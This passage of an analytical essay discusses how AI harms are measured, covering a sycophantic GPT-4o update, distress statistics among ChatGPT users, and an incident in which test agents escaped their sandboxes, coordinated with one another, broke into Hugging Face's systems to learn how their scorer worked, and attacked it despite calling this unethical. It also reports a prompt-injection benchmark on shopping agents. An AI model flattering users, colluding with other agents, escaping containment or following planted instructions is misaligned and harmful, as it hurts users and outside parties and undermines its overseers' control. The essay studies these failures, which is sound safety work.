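A case report can show that a kind of harm has occurred, and sometimes how. Like the Austin district's count of illegal passes, it can't show how common the problem is, because nobody has counted the times nothing went wrong. It also can't show that a formal guarantee failed unless somebody stated a baseline, a tolerance and an error probability in advance. OpenAI, whose systems are at the center of the two main cases here, doesn't claim to have done so.

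### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement by itself, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any test that removed the changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the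 ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

| Check | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers found it slightly "off" |

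None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not put it on the list for hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' vague complaint and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

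After two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI based this launch on averages, as other online companies do, but a larger test would not have prevented it. If users approve of flattery, more data only makes the company more confident that they approve. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

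The episode is weaker evidence about subgroups. Neither statement breaks down the effects by type of user or gives the number of people harmed, so the new version may have served almost everyone slightly worse or hurt a few people badly. The statements also describe a change in the model's general personality, whereas the simulated experiment by Williams and colleagues produced a model that singled out vulnerable users.

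OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but they don't limit the probability of releasing a harmful model, and the volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. OpenAI's first statement also promised a choice of default personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. That helps people who dislike flattery, but people who are susceptible to it may choose the most agreeable personality.

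### Users who show signs of distress

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder converted the shares into people, using a total of roughly 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 the total had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column applies the old shares to the new total:

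| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The shares may have changed since October 2025, and OpenAI published no new ones in its February and May 2026 updates. The categories also overlap. With 800 million users, the number of people in at least one category could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

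Such rare signs are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flags nine in ten of them but also one in a thousand other users. It will flag about 0.16 percent of all users, and around 60 percent of those will be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

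Even perfect counts would not measure harm caused by the model. Many of these people were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help from it. Estimating the model's effect would require comparing them with similar people who used a different version or none at all. The third category is the most likely to reflect an effect of the product, but counting attached users doesn't show whether the attachment made them worse off.

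The counts are more useful for showing how little this group affects an average. Suppose an A/B test gives each of two versions to 100,000 people, and about half of them are satisfied. Around 150 people with the new version would show signs of suicidal planning. If the new version turned all 150 from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by 0.15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 0.22 points, so the test would probably not detect the drop.

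OpenAI did examine conversations of this kind separately. It estimates that in real use, an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's guidelines 65 percent less often than the August version in conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm. For conversations about emotional reliance, the estimated reduction was about 80 percent. On difficult test conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o. This resembles a separate test for a named group, except that the group is defined by what people write rather than by age or sex.

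But the estimates for real use are relative. A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent of responses to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. If 1.2 million people each received one relevant response a week, 42,000 would still get a bad one each week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Clinicians agreed with each other in only 71 to 77 percent of cases. They also judged the text of the replies, not what happened to the people who received them.

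### What the 2026 updates add

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A request that looks harmless by itself may look different if the same person wrote about suicide the week before. On difficult internal test cases spanning several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

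In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. OpenAI reasonably presents this as evidence that the notes don't spoil ordinary conversations. The result also means that a company that launched only what the average user preferred would have had no reason to launch this safeguard.

More detailed case histories may come from the courts. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined a number of mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Evidence from these cases could show how particular conversations developed, but not how often such conversations occur, because people who sue are not a random sample of users. The claims also remain allegations until a court decides them.

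According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, put their average use at under 15 minutes a day and said that fewer than 2 percent use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row. A low average can coexist with heavy use by a few, because if 2 percent of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so the reminder's effect is unknown without a comparison to similar conversations that had no reminder.

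On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, which means much of the testing may have ended too early. According to The Korea Times, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and none produced a timely alert. The study used little more than a dozen accounts, all created for the test, so it can show that alerts sometimes fail but not how many real families are affected.

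### The break-in at Hugging Face

The people in these chatbot cases were users of the system, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had no part in their task. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations and researchers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a designated test program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that some agents instead got out of their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

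Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated independently. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

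Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents had found a shortcut to the correct flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained this way. They broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so the break-in didn't improve the score.

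The task score did not count losses to Hugging Face. In the notation of the side-street example, J stayed the same and E fell. An agent that submitted the correct flag without attacking Hugging Face would have scored the same as one that submitted it after joining the attack, so nobody could have discovered the break-in from the scores. The incident is an example of an uncounted externality but not of a failed guarantee. No baseline guarantee was in force, because OpenAI was measuring what the models could do, not certifying a new policy against an old one.

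Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes some of the harm that the score did not measure. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and informed the police. As of 16 July, it had found no sign of tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the intrusion affected customers' data. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, so some of the burden fell on them, though they were even further removed from OpenAI's test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI learned, on 20 July, that its own agents were responsible.

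Leaving Hugging Face out of the score doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical but took part anyway, often because it might help the other agents. Some declined. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 percent quickly joined it.

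This also weakens the statistics behind an average guarantee, which assume independent runs. Here one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. OpenAI could have tested truly isolated agents, seen good results, and still learned little about agents that had found a way to communicate.

The incident doesn't show how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so those that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority, and they ran without many of the company's usual safeguards. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. OpenAI ran that evaluation itself, after it knew what to look for.

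The independent investigation was limited too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern.

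OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that assess how an agent does a task as well as whether it succeeds, and that reward the agent for stopping when a task is broken. It also requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. These measures restrict what agents do instead of estimating what outsiders lose. That's probably more practical, since nobody could have listed every organisation the agents might reach.

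### Recording harm by the party that bears it

When the affected parties are known, a test can record harm to each of them. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that shop online for a user. Its benchmark, StakeBench, concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in web content and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Earlier benchmarks mostly reported an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim, which doesn't show who was harmed. For example, if an agent buys an acceptable product because of a planted instruction, the user may lose little while competing sellers lose a sale.

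StakeBench runs in a working copy of an online shop and sorts 12 kinds of harm by whether they fall on the user, a seller or the platform. Its 264 test cases cover 12 product categories. Wang and colleagues tested two agent programs, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash, in 3,168 runs under attack. They judged each run by what the agent did and the final state of the shop, rather than by what the agent wrote.

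For attacks planted in web content, they also recorded whether the attack disrupted the user's own task. Together, the two measures give four outcomes:

| | User's task intact | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | The agent resists | The task suffers but the attacker gains nothing |
| Attack succeeds | The harm is hidden behind a finished task | Both go wrong |

A third measure records erratic behavior, such as endless loops, which can occur whether or not the attack succeeds.

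Attacks planted in web content succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the program and model. Attacks on sellers were the most likely to succeed. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but mostly left the user's task intact, so a user who checks only that the order arrived would miss them, as would a developer who measures only completed tasks.

Wang and colleagues also report that harm to the platform accompanied almost every other kind of harm. This result depends partly on their definitions. For instance, sending a user's address to the wrong person also counts as a breach of the platform's authorization rules, and every planted attack on a user or seller carries at least one platform label. The finding shows that one action can harm several parties, but it gives little indication of how much the platform loses.

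As with injuries inside and outside automated cars, the overall attack success rate could fall while attacks on one party succeeded more often, so each party would need its own limit. StakeBench doesn't apply such limits because it compares existing agents with each other, not a new version with the one it would replace. But it records the kind of data needed to apply them.

The rates describe what happens once an attack is in place, not how often real shoppers encounter one, and both models are now old. StakeBench also counts successful attacks without estimating the money lost, so a slightly distorted review ranking counts as much as a large unwanted purchase. It covers only the three parties in the shop, so it would have no category for an unrelated company if an agent left the shop and damaged that company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face.
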